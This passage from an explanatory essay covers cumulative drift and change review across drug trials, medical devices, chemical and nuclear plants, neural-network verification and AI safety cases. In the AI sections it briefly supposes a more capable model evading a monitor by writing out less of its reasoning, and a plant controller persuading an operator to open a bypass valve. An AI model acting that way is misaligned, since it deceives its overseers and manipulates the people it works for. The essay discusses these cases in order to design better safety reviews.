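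The two studies are compatible. The tolerances are loose enough to allow a decline, but the treatments companies have put forward have mostly been good enough to prevent one. A decline would become more likely if companies began to develop cheaper drugs that only just pass.

The comparison drug may also be unproven, in which case a new drug can match it and still be useless. *Comparative Effectiveness Research* cites a review of 162 non-inferiority trials, of which 101 used a comparison drug that nobody had previously shown to be effective.

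### The ancestry of a hip implant

In the United States, a medical device can reach the market through a chain of comparisons that starts from an untested device. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and so on back to devices that were on sale before the system began in 1976. Congress wanted high-risk devices to go through a stricter process that requires clinical data, but in December 2012 the FDA could still clear 19 high-risk types by equivalence, including metal-on-metal hip implants.

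*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces DePuy's ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. The agency's record, which Innolitics reproduces, lists it as a line extension of earlier ASR systems, so the last step in the chain looked small. Two months later, Australia's joint-replacement registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put that rate at about 13 percent within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

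Ardaugh and colleagues chose this lineage because the last device failed, and it does not show hip implants becoming steadily worse, as 20 measured losses of 2 percent would. Evidence of how that device performed in patients was missing. A manufacturer could claim equivalence based on design and materials, and could claim it to separate pieces of earlier devices, so a new combination could fail even if every part resembled an older one. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the high rate of repeat surgery was evident in the Australian data after nine months.

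UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a voluntarily recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found it misbranded. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices and reports that 32 of 51 recent ones trace back to a predicate with a design recall. Long lineages make such links likely even when design recalls are rare. Only 1.6 percent of all the devices had a design recall, but if a device had 60 ancestors picked at random, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one of those ancestors had a design recall.

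The FDA has a stricter rule for manufacturers that modify their own devices. Its October 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, tells them to compare the modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared and to consider the cumulative effect of the changes since then. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify its tenth small change by comparing it only with the ninth. Applying the rule takes judgement. Citeline's *Industry Urges FDA To Distinguish Between 510(k) Modification Factors* reports that companies commenting on a draft asked the FDA to clarify when accumulated changes require a new submission.

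The reference still moves at every clearance. If each change lowers performance by 2 percent and the manufacturer submits the device for review after every fifth change, each reviewer sees a device about 10 percent worse than the last cleared version. That is much easier to notice than 2 percent. But if four reviewers in a row accept a drop of that size, the device is again at 67 percent of its original performance.

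### Keeping the original available

The most reliable reference is the original system in working order. Old test scores are a poor substitute because conditions change, as they did in the drug simulations when patients became less responsive. An archive should include the original software and settings, the test inputs, the raw results and instructions for repeating the tests. Engineers can then run the original and newest versions side by side under current conditions, much as SEABench paired each evolving agent with an unchanged copy.

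*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies this idea to treatment length by testing all the lengths in one trial. This avoids the biocreep that can result from a series of trials, each testing a shorter course against the last one accepted. Sometimes researchers cannot repeat the original comparison, for instance because a placebo would now be unethical. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the tolerance at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials.

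Each new version should pass a comparison with the previous version and another with the first. The comparison with the previous version catches a sudden loss and points to the change that caused it, while the comparison with the first catches small losses that add up. If the tolerances are 2 percent against the previous version and 5 percent against the first, two successive losses of 2 percent would pass, leaving 96.0 percent of the original performance, but a third would fail at 94.1 percent. Comparing only with the first version could miss a large loss. If a system had improved from 100 to 130 and an update then cut it to 96, it would pass despite losing about a quarter of its performance.

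### When the reference is wrong

A fixed reference may never have been realistic. NASA, for example, never met its rule against debris from the shuttle's tank. The choice of starting date can also be arbitrary. Moore and colleagues used 1981–1990 as their baseline because their temperature data began in 1981. Climate Central (2019) applied their findings to a single winter but used 1880–1929 as the historical baseline. The same winter would look less unusually warm compared with 1981–1990.

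A state that someone has evaluated thoroughly on its own merits is a better reference than one chosen merely because it is the oldest. An implant from before 1976 that nobody had tested would be a poor reference, however carefully the FDA preserved it. Regulators who judge new AI models against a reference model face the same choice.

References also become obsolete. A plant's old tests may be designed for a feedstock it no longer buys, and if they stay in force, the staff will learn to ignore them. But replacing the tests can erase the record of earlier decline. Suppose the original controller passed 90 percent of the old tests and the current one passes 85 percent. The engineers write new tests, find that the current controller passes 78 percent, and record that as the baseline. Comparisons with this baseline leave out the earlier five-point fall. If the engineers also run the archived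 original on the new tests and it passes 84 percent, they can record a six-point fall and retire the old tests without hiding the loss.

To replace a reference openly, its owner should write down what is wrong with the old one, run both for a while and publish both sets of results. The reason for replacing it must concern the reference itself, as a change of feedstock does. Repeated failures by new versions are not a valid reason, although they may justify checking whether the test still measures what it should. Any loss people have already accepted should carry over to the new reference, so the controller starts six points down instead of at zero.

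## Reviewing changes one at a time and in total

Comparing a system with its original version reveals losses that have already happened. Chemical plants also try to prevent such losses by reviewing each change before anyone makes it, a practice known as management of change. The US rule for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals, section 1910.119(l) in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a written procedure that covers five things before a change goes ahead:

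- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to the operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also train the affected workers before restarting the process, and update the plant's safety information if the change makes it out of date.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without this exemption, a plant would need a review to swap a worn gasket for an identical one. But a replacement can satisfy the specification and still be worse than the old part. Suppose the specification allows a cooling pump to deliver between 95 and 105 litres a minute. Replacing a pump that delivers 104 with one that delivers 96 counts as a replacement in kind, although the flow falls by almost 8 percent.

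### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The standard example of an unreviewed change is the explosion at Nypro's chemical works at Flixborough, England, on June 1, 1974. It killed 28 people and injured 53 (Marsh, 2023, *Temporary Reactor Bypass Line Rupture*). The plant made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. In March, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary bent pipe between two bellows (flexible metal joints).

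A Cambridge engineer told Chemistry World that someone sketched the layout in chalk on the workshop floor. According to HSE, Britain's safety regulator, the company did not fully assess the consequences, made only limited calculations, produced no drawing and did not pressure-test the installed pipe.

The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports that later calculations showed the bypass could withstand normal operation, but the bellows would probably buckle at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The plant's relief valve opened only at 11.0 bar, so the temporary pipe had moved the safety boundary below the pressure at which the valve opened. An engineer who had to write down the technical basis for the pipe would have had a good chance of noticing this.

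The plant ran for almost two months without obvious problems, so the official inquiry spent much of its time on other explanations. According to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1975), the inquiry firmly concluded that the inadequately supported pipe had ruptured.

The crack probably had a similar origin. According to Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the inquiry found that staff had dealt with an earlier small leak by spraying the reactor with cooling water. The water contained nitrates, which can crack steel under stress. Mundy adds that few people in 1974 were familiar with what engineers now call management of change.

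### Changes that trigger no review

Flixborough's bypass was one large change, the kind that management of change handles well. Gradual change is harder because the procedure starts only when someone notices a change and files a request, which people don't do for corrosion or the retirement of an experienced operator. The US rule's guidance also lets operators vary temperature, pressure and flow within set limits, and calls for a review only when a change would exceed those limits. A plant can therefore move from the middle of its permitted range to the edge without review. Reviewers approve the remaining changes one at a time, and someone who sees a single request can't tell how much margin the earlier ones used.

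Safety engineers call the result creeping change. Small changes accumulate, often unnoticed, and nobody studies their combined hazards. The HSE highlighted the problem in a 2014 report on ageing offshore oil and gas installations, and in 2017 the Energy Institute published a method for finding it, called creeping change hazard identification. A team works through a list of keywords, as in an ordinary hazard review, but looks for gradual shifts in the plant and the organisation.

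Periodic reviews can also find creeping change. The US rule requires a team to update the hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. Some companies focus on the changes made since the last analysis and on trends in their safety measurements.

### Easington's flare

*Creeping Change* (Berriman, 2019) describes a case at the Easington Gas Terminal in Yorkshire. Berriman worked for the terminal's operator as a safety engineer. On January 17, 2018, the terminal's flare, which burns off unwanted gas, produced a 20-metre flame and thick black smoke. Liquid fuel burned in a pool beneath it. All 102 people on site went to their muster points, and nobody was hurt.

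The liquid came from a process that heats condensate, a petrol-like liquid, to drive off lighter gases. A cooler then turns part of the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a drum. The company installed the cooler in 1983 for continuous operation and sent the remaining gas to a compressor. It later disconnected the compressor, sent the gas to the flare, and began running the process in batches. In 1995 it also converted an old gas pipeline into the vent pipe leading to the flare. The pipe had been built to slope down away from the flare, so liquid that condensed in it ran back and collected at a low point near the process.

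Investigators calculated that about 2 litres a day would condense in the pipe with both of the cooler's fans working, 9 litres with one fan and up to 50 litres with none. One fan had been off since maintenance three months earlier. The electronic record showed that workers had removed the fan's lock, but it was still there. Operators believed that their screen showed whether the fans were running, but it showed only whether the control system had sent the command to run.

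After the fire, the company drained about 3,900 litres from the pipe. At 2 litres a day, that amount would take more than five years to collect. Three months at 9 litres a day would produce only about 800 litres, so if the model is roughly right, most of the liquid came from causes other than the missing fan. On the day of the fire, the heater failed to start four times. At the fifth attempt the control valve was fully open, and the surge of flow helped carry the liquid to the flare.

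A full hazard review in 2017 had identified the danger, and one of its 152 recommendations was to check whether the pipe's route could let slugs of liquid reach the flare. The check was due three months after the report, but the fire happened before that deadline. Some of the other recommendations were still open in early 2019. The investigation of the fire added 31 more recommendations, including moving a valve to remove the low point and showing operators whether the fans were actually running.

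Berriman presents the case as a reason to look for creeping change, and the company planned to use the new method. But an ordinary review had found this hazard, so the case is not evidence that a review designed to find creeping change would have done better. The ordinary review came too late to prevent decades of accumulated changes, and the company did not act on it quickly enough. Berriman fairly argues that resources are limited and priorities keep changing, but delaying a recommendation does not make the hazard less dangerous.

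### Adding up risk at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have gone further in putting numbers on accumulated change. A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. One of its main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core. Regulatory Guide 1.174 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses this number to judge changes that need the agency's approval. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the current version, distinguishes three sizes of increase:

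| Added core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Very small, so the plant's total need not be calculated |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considered only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Not normally considered |

Similar thresholds, ten times lower, apply to accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early. The NRC treats all these thresholds as approximate.

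Suppose a plant makes twenty changes over several years and each adds 0.9 in a million. Each counts as very small, but together they add 18 in a million. A single request for that increase would fall in the bottom row of the table. If the plant started at 50 in a million, it is now at 68, which is 36 percent higher but still below 100.

The thresholds alone would not stop this, because the guide sets no separate cap on the sum of past increases. Under the guide, the plant's owner should track them. If a request brings the results close to the thresholds or slightly past them, the owner should report the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in risk, and explain whether a smaller increase would be practical. Each request should also list any changes already submitted for approval that the risk model doesn't yet include, along with their calculated effects, the equipment affected,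 any non-numerical arguments and any compensating measures the owner promised. The NRC wants evidence that owners also use risk models to reduce risk, not only to justify increases.

Updating the model matters because risks don't always add. Suppose a fault occurs once in a hundred years and damages the core only if two independent pumps both fail. If each pump fails one time in a hundred, the core damage frequency from this fault is 1 in a million per year. Less frequent maintenance of the first pump raises its failure rate to 1.9 percent, which adds 0.9 in a million. Doing the same to the second pump would also add 0.9 if engineers compared it with the original plant. With both changes, however, the frequency is

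0.01 × 0.019 × 0.019 = 3.61 in a million

The combined increase is 2.61 in a million, whereas adding the two separate increases gives 1.8 in a million. If the model already includes the first change, the second adds 1.71 in a million, which no longer counts as very small.

The NRC acknowledges that the models used to calculate risk cannot explicitly include how an organisation's performance affects it. A plant whose managers slowly become less careful might therefore have the same calculated risk as before. This is one reason the guide also requires adequate safety margins, several layers of defence and monitoring after a change.

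The requirement to consider the total effect of changes used to be more prominent. A draft principle quoted by NRC staff (1997) was that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" should be small. The corresponding principle in the 2018 guide mentions only the increases, although another passage in the guide calls for considering the total.

The guide also leaves out changes that plants may make without asking the NRC first, under a rule known as 50.59. In June the NRC (2026) endorsed a risk-based alternative to that rule's existing criteria. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) explains a further proposal, which would let plants use numerical limits under the rule. Each change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million, and the plant's total would have to stay below 100 in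 a million. This limits the total only loosely, because a plant that started at 50 in a million could make about a hundred changes just under the individual limit before reaching the total limit.

The committee, which advises the NRC, generally supports the proposal but warns that so many rules are changing so quickly that they could interact badly. It asks the staff to look for such interactions before finishing. In a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress ask whether the NRC has evaluated the cumulative effect of 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and what results would make it restore a requirement. The letter doesn't show that safety has declined, but regulators who review their rules one at a time can miss their cumulative effect, just as plant owners can.

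### MCAS and the people who did not know

A change can also make an earlier review obsolete. Barkett and colleagues use Boeing's MCAS software as an example of normalized deviance. MCAS could originally move the 737 MAX's horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and Boeing assessed the hazard of a false activation on that basis. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and raised the limit there to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so repeated activations could move the tail further than a single one.

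The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the US aviation regulator's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the regulator certification documents detailing the change. The manuals that airlines gave their pilots did not explain MCAS. In the two 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the software, and 346 people died.

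Reviewing only the new limit would have missed part of the problem, because several other decisions depended on the old limit of 0.6 degrees. If Boeing had kept a list of the documents that assumed the old limit, it could have sent each one back to its owner for review when the limit changed. The list would have included the hazard assessment and the justification for how much training pilots needed.

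### A register with a running total

A plant needs a register of all its changes so that it can review them in total as well as one at a time. The register should include replacements in kind, though each may need only one line. It should also include changes meant to improve safety, since these can do harm, as NASA's stronger O-ring leak test did.

Each entry should name the assumptions that the change affects and estimate how much it uses of any margin that other changes share. Suppose a plant had 50 kilowatts of spare cooling at its last full review. Any change that uses up to 6 kilowatts needs only an ordinary review, but the plant must do a full review before the total exceeds 15:

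| Proposed change | Assumption affected | Cooling used (kW) | Running total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feedstock | Heat from the reaction | 4 | 4 |
| Weaker pump, still within specification | Flow of cooling water | 2 | 6 |
| Bypass one heat exchanger for 30 days | All exchangers available | 6 | 12 |
| Raise production | Heat from the reaction | 5 | 17 |

The production increase uses less cooling than the bypass, but it needs a full review because it affects the same assumption as the new feedstock. If the feedstock releases more heat per tonne and the plant processes more tonnes, the two effects multiply, so reviewers should calculate them together.

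The owners have a reason to remove the bypass on time, because the total then falls to 6 and they can raise production without a full review. According to the US rule's guidance, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a time limit. Like exceptions to a specification, temporary changes need expiry dates, and the affected equipment should stop if an expired change is still in place.

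Improvements can reduce the total, but only if they protect against the same danger. When a nuclear plant combines several changes in one request, the NRC does not want it to offset a higher risk from likely faults with a lower risk from rare events, such as earthquakes. The plant should also keep a second total measured from its original design, because a total that restarts after every full review loses its fixed reference point. Nobody records corrosion as a change, so the plant still needs inspections and a full review at fixed intervals, even if the running total stays low.

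Reviewing changes both individually and in total takes a lot of work. If a plant makes 400 changes a year and each entry takes an extra half-hour, keeping the register takes 200 hours a year. A full review by six people over four weeks takes another 960 hours. Acting on the findings may take more work than either, as Easington's 152 recommendations suggest. Delays from the extra paperwork can also discourage useful improvements, so it makes sense to keep the form for minor changes short.

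Under time pressure, people can easily start to treat the register as a formality. They may write "none" for the effect on margins without checking, split a large change into several small ones, or describe a modification as a replacement in kind. A cluster of entries just below the limit for an ordinary review is a warning sign. Auditors can also pick equipment at random and compare it with the register. If one item in ten has an unregistered modification, checking 20 items gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. They need to look at the equipment itself, because at Easington the electronic record had already marked the fan's lock as removed.

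Managers also need to see how many safety actions are overdue, and to put a temporary precaution in place when an important action has to wait. If full reviews happen so often that staff rush through them, the owners will be tempted to raise the total that triggers a full review. Raising it requires the same written evidence as loosening any other limit.

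## Re-verifying each new AI model version against the same specification

A change register can describe a new pump in one line, but a new version of an AI model is harder to describe because retraining can alter every weight at once. A proof that the old version meets the specification applies only to the old weights, even if the specification hasn't changed.

Suppose the chemical plant's controller contains a neural network that its developers retrain every month. Before a new version takes over, the engineers have to prove that it meets the specification, or show that the old proof still covers it. The proof has to cover every action the new version can take. They also have to recheck the world model, since a controller that runs the plant differently may create conditions the world model doesn't describe. The version they verified also has to be the one that is running. Ammann considers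 this an open problem, because someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in question. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the network's weights with the proof would help, though it would not cover the software around the network.

Repeating a full proof every month can be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to use what they learned from the previous version.

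### Reusing the case splits of an old proof

Most of this research concerns networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. To prove that a network's output stays within a limit for a range of inputs, a verifier calculates the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer. If a neuron's sum could have either sign, the verifier has to approximate, and after many approximations the final range may be too wide to prove that the output stays within the limit.

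The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one where that neuron's sum is negative and one where it isn't. Within each case the neuron needs no approximation. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the limit. With 30 uncertain neurons there could be about a billion cases, so the choice of which neurons to split matters a great deal.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save this tree of cases and use it again when the weights change. Their tool, IVAN, works as follows:

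1. It verifies the original network and records how much each split helped.
2. It removes the splits that helped little, which leaves a smaller tree.
3. It calculates new bounds for the new network in each of the remaining final cases.
4. If a bound is still too loose, it splits that case further, favouring splits that worked well before.

In the paper's small example, verifying the new network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree takes five, and removing an unhelpful split reduces this to three. IVAN reuses only the division into cases and recalculates every bound it relies on, so a badly chosen tree wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

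Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons, mostly after rounding the weights to fewer bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. In the best case, IVAN cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. When they made random changes of 2 percent to every weight, IVAN was faster than verifying from scratch on all five networks they tried, but with changes of 10 percent it was slower on four of them.

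*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that starts with the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from networks of 512 to 6,756 neurons, Olive was mostly two to seven times as fast as a fresh proof. It gained most over IVAN when the new version broke the specification, which helps developers reject bad updates quickly. But when the researchers set 7 percent of the weights to zero in two of the larger networks, Olive took roughly 8 and 14 times as long as a fresh proof. On two smaller networks it did very well even with 12 percent of the weights removed, so developers can't use a single percentage to decide when to abandon the old tree.

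Proofs are easier to reuse for ordinary software than for neural networks. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the joint design of AI hardware and software, describes a method that keeps a proof as long as nothing it depends on has changed. In one five-step design, this cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. A programmer's edit often affects a small part of a program, as Ugare and colleagues point out, but retraining usually changes weights in many layers, which affects nearly all of the old proof.

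Other work from 2026 speeds up repeated checks of a single network. A verifier can store combinations of neuron states that it has found to be impossible and skip them when it checks a narrower range of inputs. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, made verification up to 1.9 times as fast this way. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit of reusing intermediate results varied widely and that reuse sometimes slowed verification down. They developed a method that chooses when to reuse results, which was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier one. These methods can shorten the verification of a new version once it has begun, but they don't transfer the old version's proof to it.

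### Bounding the difference between two versions

Developers can also ask how far the new version's output can differ from the old one's. Calculating each version's output range separately can greatly overestimate this difference, because it ignores the fact that both versions receive the same input. Suppose one network computes 2.1*x* and the other 2*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1. Their outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 4.1. For the same *x*, however, the outputs differ by 0.1*x*, which is at most 0.1.

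Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced differential verification to make use of this. Their method pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and calculates the difference between them, layer by layer. For a single connection, with weight *w* and input *x* in the old network and *w′* and *x′* in the new one, the difference is

*w′x′* − *wx* = *w′*(*x′* − *x*) + (*w′* − *w*)*x*

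If the weight rises from 2 to 2.1, the old input is between 0 and 1, and the old and new inputs differ by at most 0.02, the results differ by at most 2.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.142. If the output bound is too loose, the method splits the input range and recomputes the bound on each part.

Paulsen and colleagues shortened the weights of 49 networks, with 300 to 4,096 neurons, from 32 bits to 16, and tried to prove 842 bounds on the resulting differences in the networks' outputs. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745, and neither of two existing tools proved more than 413. The existing tools could not prove that two identical copies of a network always agree. But on the largest network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel of an image could change slightly. *NeuroDiff* (2020) built on the method by keeping formulas for the differences where ReluDiff had used fixed ranges.

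*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reported a median speedup of more than 300-fold over a leading general verifier, on networks that classify particle jets for CERN. This isn't comparable with IVAN's 2.4-fold speedup, because the general verifier was not designed to compare two networks. The advantage disappeared when Teuber, Kern and colleagues tried to prove that two networks always choose the same class, and they argue that this limitation applies to all differential verification. If a network scores "keep running" at 0.51 and "shut down" at 0.49, a shift of just over 0.01 in each score can reverse the decision. They suggest proving agreement only where the network is confident, which their tool could do for many more cases.

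A differential proof is attractive because it requires defining only how much the two versions may differ, not what correct behaviour is. For the same reason, it cannot detect a fault that both versions share.

### When the old proof runs out

A bound on the difference becomes a safety argument when engineers combine it with a proof about the first version. Suppose they have proved that the first version's output stays at least 0.30 below its limit for every input the proof covers. Differential verification then shows that each update shifts the output by at most 0.04. After *k* updates, the margin to the limit is at least

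0.30 − 0.04*k*

This is 0.02 after seven updates, so the old proof still covers the controller, but it falls to −0.02 after the eighth, and the controller then needs a new proof. A reviewer who approved each update because a change of 0.04 is small would have approved the eighth too.

The controller may still be safe after the eighth update, since some updates may have moved its output away from the limit. The engineers can check this by comparing the newest version directly with the first. If the total shift is at most 0.11, for example, the old proof still covers the controller, with 0.19 to spare. If they can't show that the total shift is small enough, they have to verify the newest version itself. Suppose this gives a margin of 0.26. They must then count down from 0.26, not the original 0.30, so the new proof covers six further updates instead of seven. They should also keep the old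 margins, because a fall to 0.19 and then 0.10 in later proofs would show that the controller is drifting toward its limit even though every version has passed.

Ugare and colleagues derived a similar allowance for changes to a network's last layer. The old tree of cases still works, without further splits, if the total change in those weights is at most

*m* / (*cs*)

Here *m* is the margin the verifier calculated, *s* is the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer, and *c* is the size of the coefficients in the property. Size means the square root of the sum of squares. With *m* = 0.30, *c* = 1 and *s* = 10, the weights can change by up to 0.03 in total. Seven changes of 0.004 add up to at most 0.028, but eight could reach 0.032.

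Both calculations assume that the limit applies to the network's output itself. If the output is a heating rate and the limit is a temperature, a shift of 0.04 degrees per minute could add 2.4 degrees in an hour. The engineers would then need a bound on how the whole plant behaves over time.

### How developers reassess language models

None of these methods can yet verify a frontier language model. The largest network in the experiments on changed weights had fewer than 10,000 neurons, while frontier models have many billions of weights. The methods also generally compare networks with the same structure and similar weights, which a lightly fine-tuned model might share with its predecessor but a new generation usually wouldn't. No one has a mathematical specification for most of what people want from a language model, such as not helping to build a weapon.

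Developers therefore judge new versions by tests and, increasingly, by safety cases. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted the idea. In industries such as aviation, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Frontier AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification for a single deployment decision, written after development.

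A one-off safety argument is particularly problematic when new versions come out quickly, because developers can easily copy most of the previous argument. Suppose a safety case includes the claims that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided, that a monitor would notice an attempt, and that staff answer alarms within an hour. A more capable version could undermine the first claim, and also the second if it writes out less of its reasoning. If developers label each claim with the version its evidence came from, a reviewer can see, for example, that nobody has tested the monitor on any of the last four versions.

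Repeating every test after every minor update would be impractical, so developers and regulators need rules for when changes add up to a full reassessment:

| Rule | What prompts a fuller assessment | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Moving: the last evaluation |
| Anthropic's policy, late 2026 | A regular risk report, plus extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Moving: the latest risk report |
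| EU Code of Practice | The model is not similar enough to a reference model | Fixed until the developer adopts another qualifying reference |
| FDA change control plan | An update falls outside the authorised plan | Fixed: the version the FDA reviewed |

Effective compute measures training scale, including gains from better algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy combined the fourfold trigger with a sixfold safety buffer that version 2.0 dropped. A model that passed with the full buffer had room for one fourfold increase but not two, which would multiply effective compute by sixteen. The same reasoning applies to the margin of 0.30. The trigger was measured from the last evaluation, but the evaluation tested for specified dangerous capabilities, so moving the starting point did not by itself move the limit.

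Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has relied on risk reports every three to six months. Each report has to assess the danger itself, not only the change since the previous report. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the model affects the report's analysis. Small gains can accumulate between reports, though only for a few months. The main weakness is that the company decides what counts as significant.

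The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, introduce materially different risk scenarios, or differ in other known ways likely to increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. A model that qualified only by comparison can't become the next reference, which prevents the chains that cause biocreep. But a reference model from before the Code may never have had a full assessment, so this exception resembles the FDA's acceptance of implants from before 1976.

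Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI, the manufacturer describes its intended updates in advance, explains how it will test them, and assesses their risks individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, updates that follow it need no new submission. If another manufacturer later claims equivalence to the device, US law requires a comparison with the version from before those updates. This gives regulators a fixed reference, but whether the plan itself prevents drift depends on its tests. If each update may be up to 1 percentage point worse than the last, small losses can accumulate, whereas requiring every update to detect at least 90 percent of tumours sets a limit on the total decline.

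### When the model outgrows the specification

A new model version can meet every requirement of an unchanged specification and still be more dangerous than the last one. Suppose the plant's specification covers heating and cooling, the only things the first controller could adjust. A later version can also send messages to the operators. The temperature proof remains valid for the controller's heating and cooling commands, but it doesn't cover a message that persuades an operator to open a bypass valve.

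This can happen even if the tools stay the same. The first version may have had the same message box but used it only to report readings, while a more capable version can use it to argue. Similarly, a rule about refusing harmful requests may be adequate for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it covers much less of what can go wrong once the model can run code, spend money or work unattended for hours. The EU Code covers part of this problem by treating access to additional tools as a possible reason for a developer to update a model's safety report.

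If harm occurs because the model violated the specification, the model or its verification has failed, but if the model met the specification, the specification is inadequate. Developers can look for such inadequacies before an accident by asking testers to cause harm in a simulation without breaking any written rule. One success shows a gap in the specification, while a failure to find one is weaker evidence that no gap exists, especially if the testers are less inventive than the model.

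Engineers can also detect the problem from logs of the model's actions. If the specification covered 98 percent of 10,000 daily actions when they wrote it and now covers 80 percent, the number of uncovered actions has risen from 200 to 2,000 a day. This count would miss a familiar action with a new purpose, such as the persuasive message. The engineers should therefore record which abilities they left out of the specification because the first version lacked them, and test each new version for those. If the first controller couldn't write a convincing argument and the sixth can, the rules on messages need revision even if no operator has yet followed bad advice.

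The software can block a new kind of action, or require a person to approve it, until someone writes rules for it. Once the engineers add those rules, they need a new proof even if the weights are the same, because the old margin of 0.30 measured only the distance to the old limit.

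## Extending an operating envelope in deliberate steps

People sometimes have good reason to move closer to a limit. Before a new aircraft enters service, for example, pilots have to fly it near its highest speed. Test crews approach that speed in small steps, as happens in drift, but they follow a procedure meant to reveal the limit before they reach it.

### Testing for flutter

Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can grow until the aircraft breaks. Early pilots simply flew to the maximum speed to see whether the aircraft was stable, as Kehoe recounts in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995). In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe began deliberately shaking aircraft in flight and measuring the response, repeating the test at higher and higher speeds. His method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed in 1938,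 probably because the equipment shook the structure too weakly and recorded its response poorly.

Modern tests still follow von Schlippe's idea:

1. Engineers calculate the speed at which flutter should begin from the aircraft's stiffness, mass and aerodynamics. They check the calculation by vibrating the real aircraft on the ground, and often with a model in a wind tunnel.
2. They fit sensors that send measurements to a control room during the flight.
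3. The pilot holds a steady speed, well below the predicted limit at first, while a device shakes the structure.
4. The engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly each vibration dies out, and compare it with the prediction.
5. If the results agree, the pilot moves to a slightly higher speed.

The team decides before the flight how much vibration is acceptable, so that nobody has to negotiate a limit in the air. The process takes a long time, and the F-14 fighter needed 489 rounds of shaking to clear its basic envelope.

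A flight test without flutter is weak evidence that an aircraft is stable unless the test shook it hard enough. In a test in the 1950s, an aircraft seemed stable at one speed when the pilot only kicked the rudder, but small rockets set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a light aircraft, the Transavia PL-12, passed its flutter test but later began to oscillate violently in rough weather, which shook it harder than the test had.

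### From measured damping to a speed limit

Suppose engineers measure damping of 6 percent at 300 knots, 5 percent at 320 and 4 percent at 340. At zero damping a vibration no longer dies out, and beyond that it grows. The damping falls by 1 percentage point every 20 knots, so a straight line reaches zero at

340 + 4 × 20 = 420 knots

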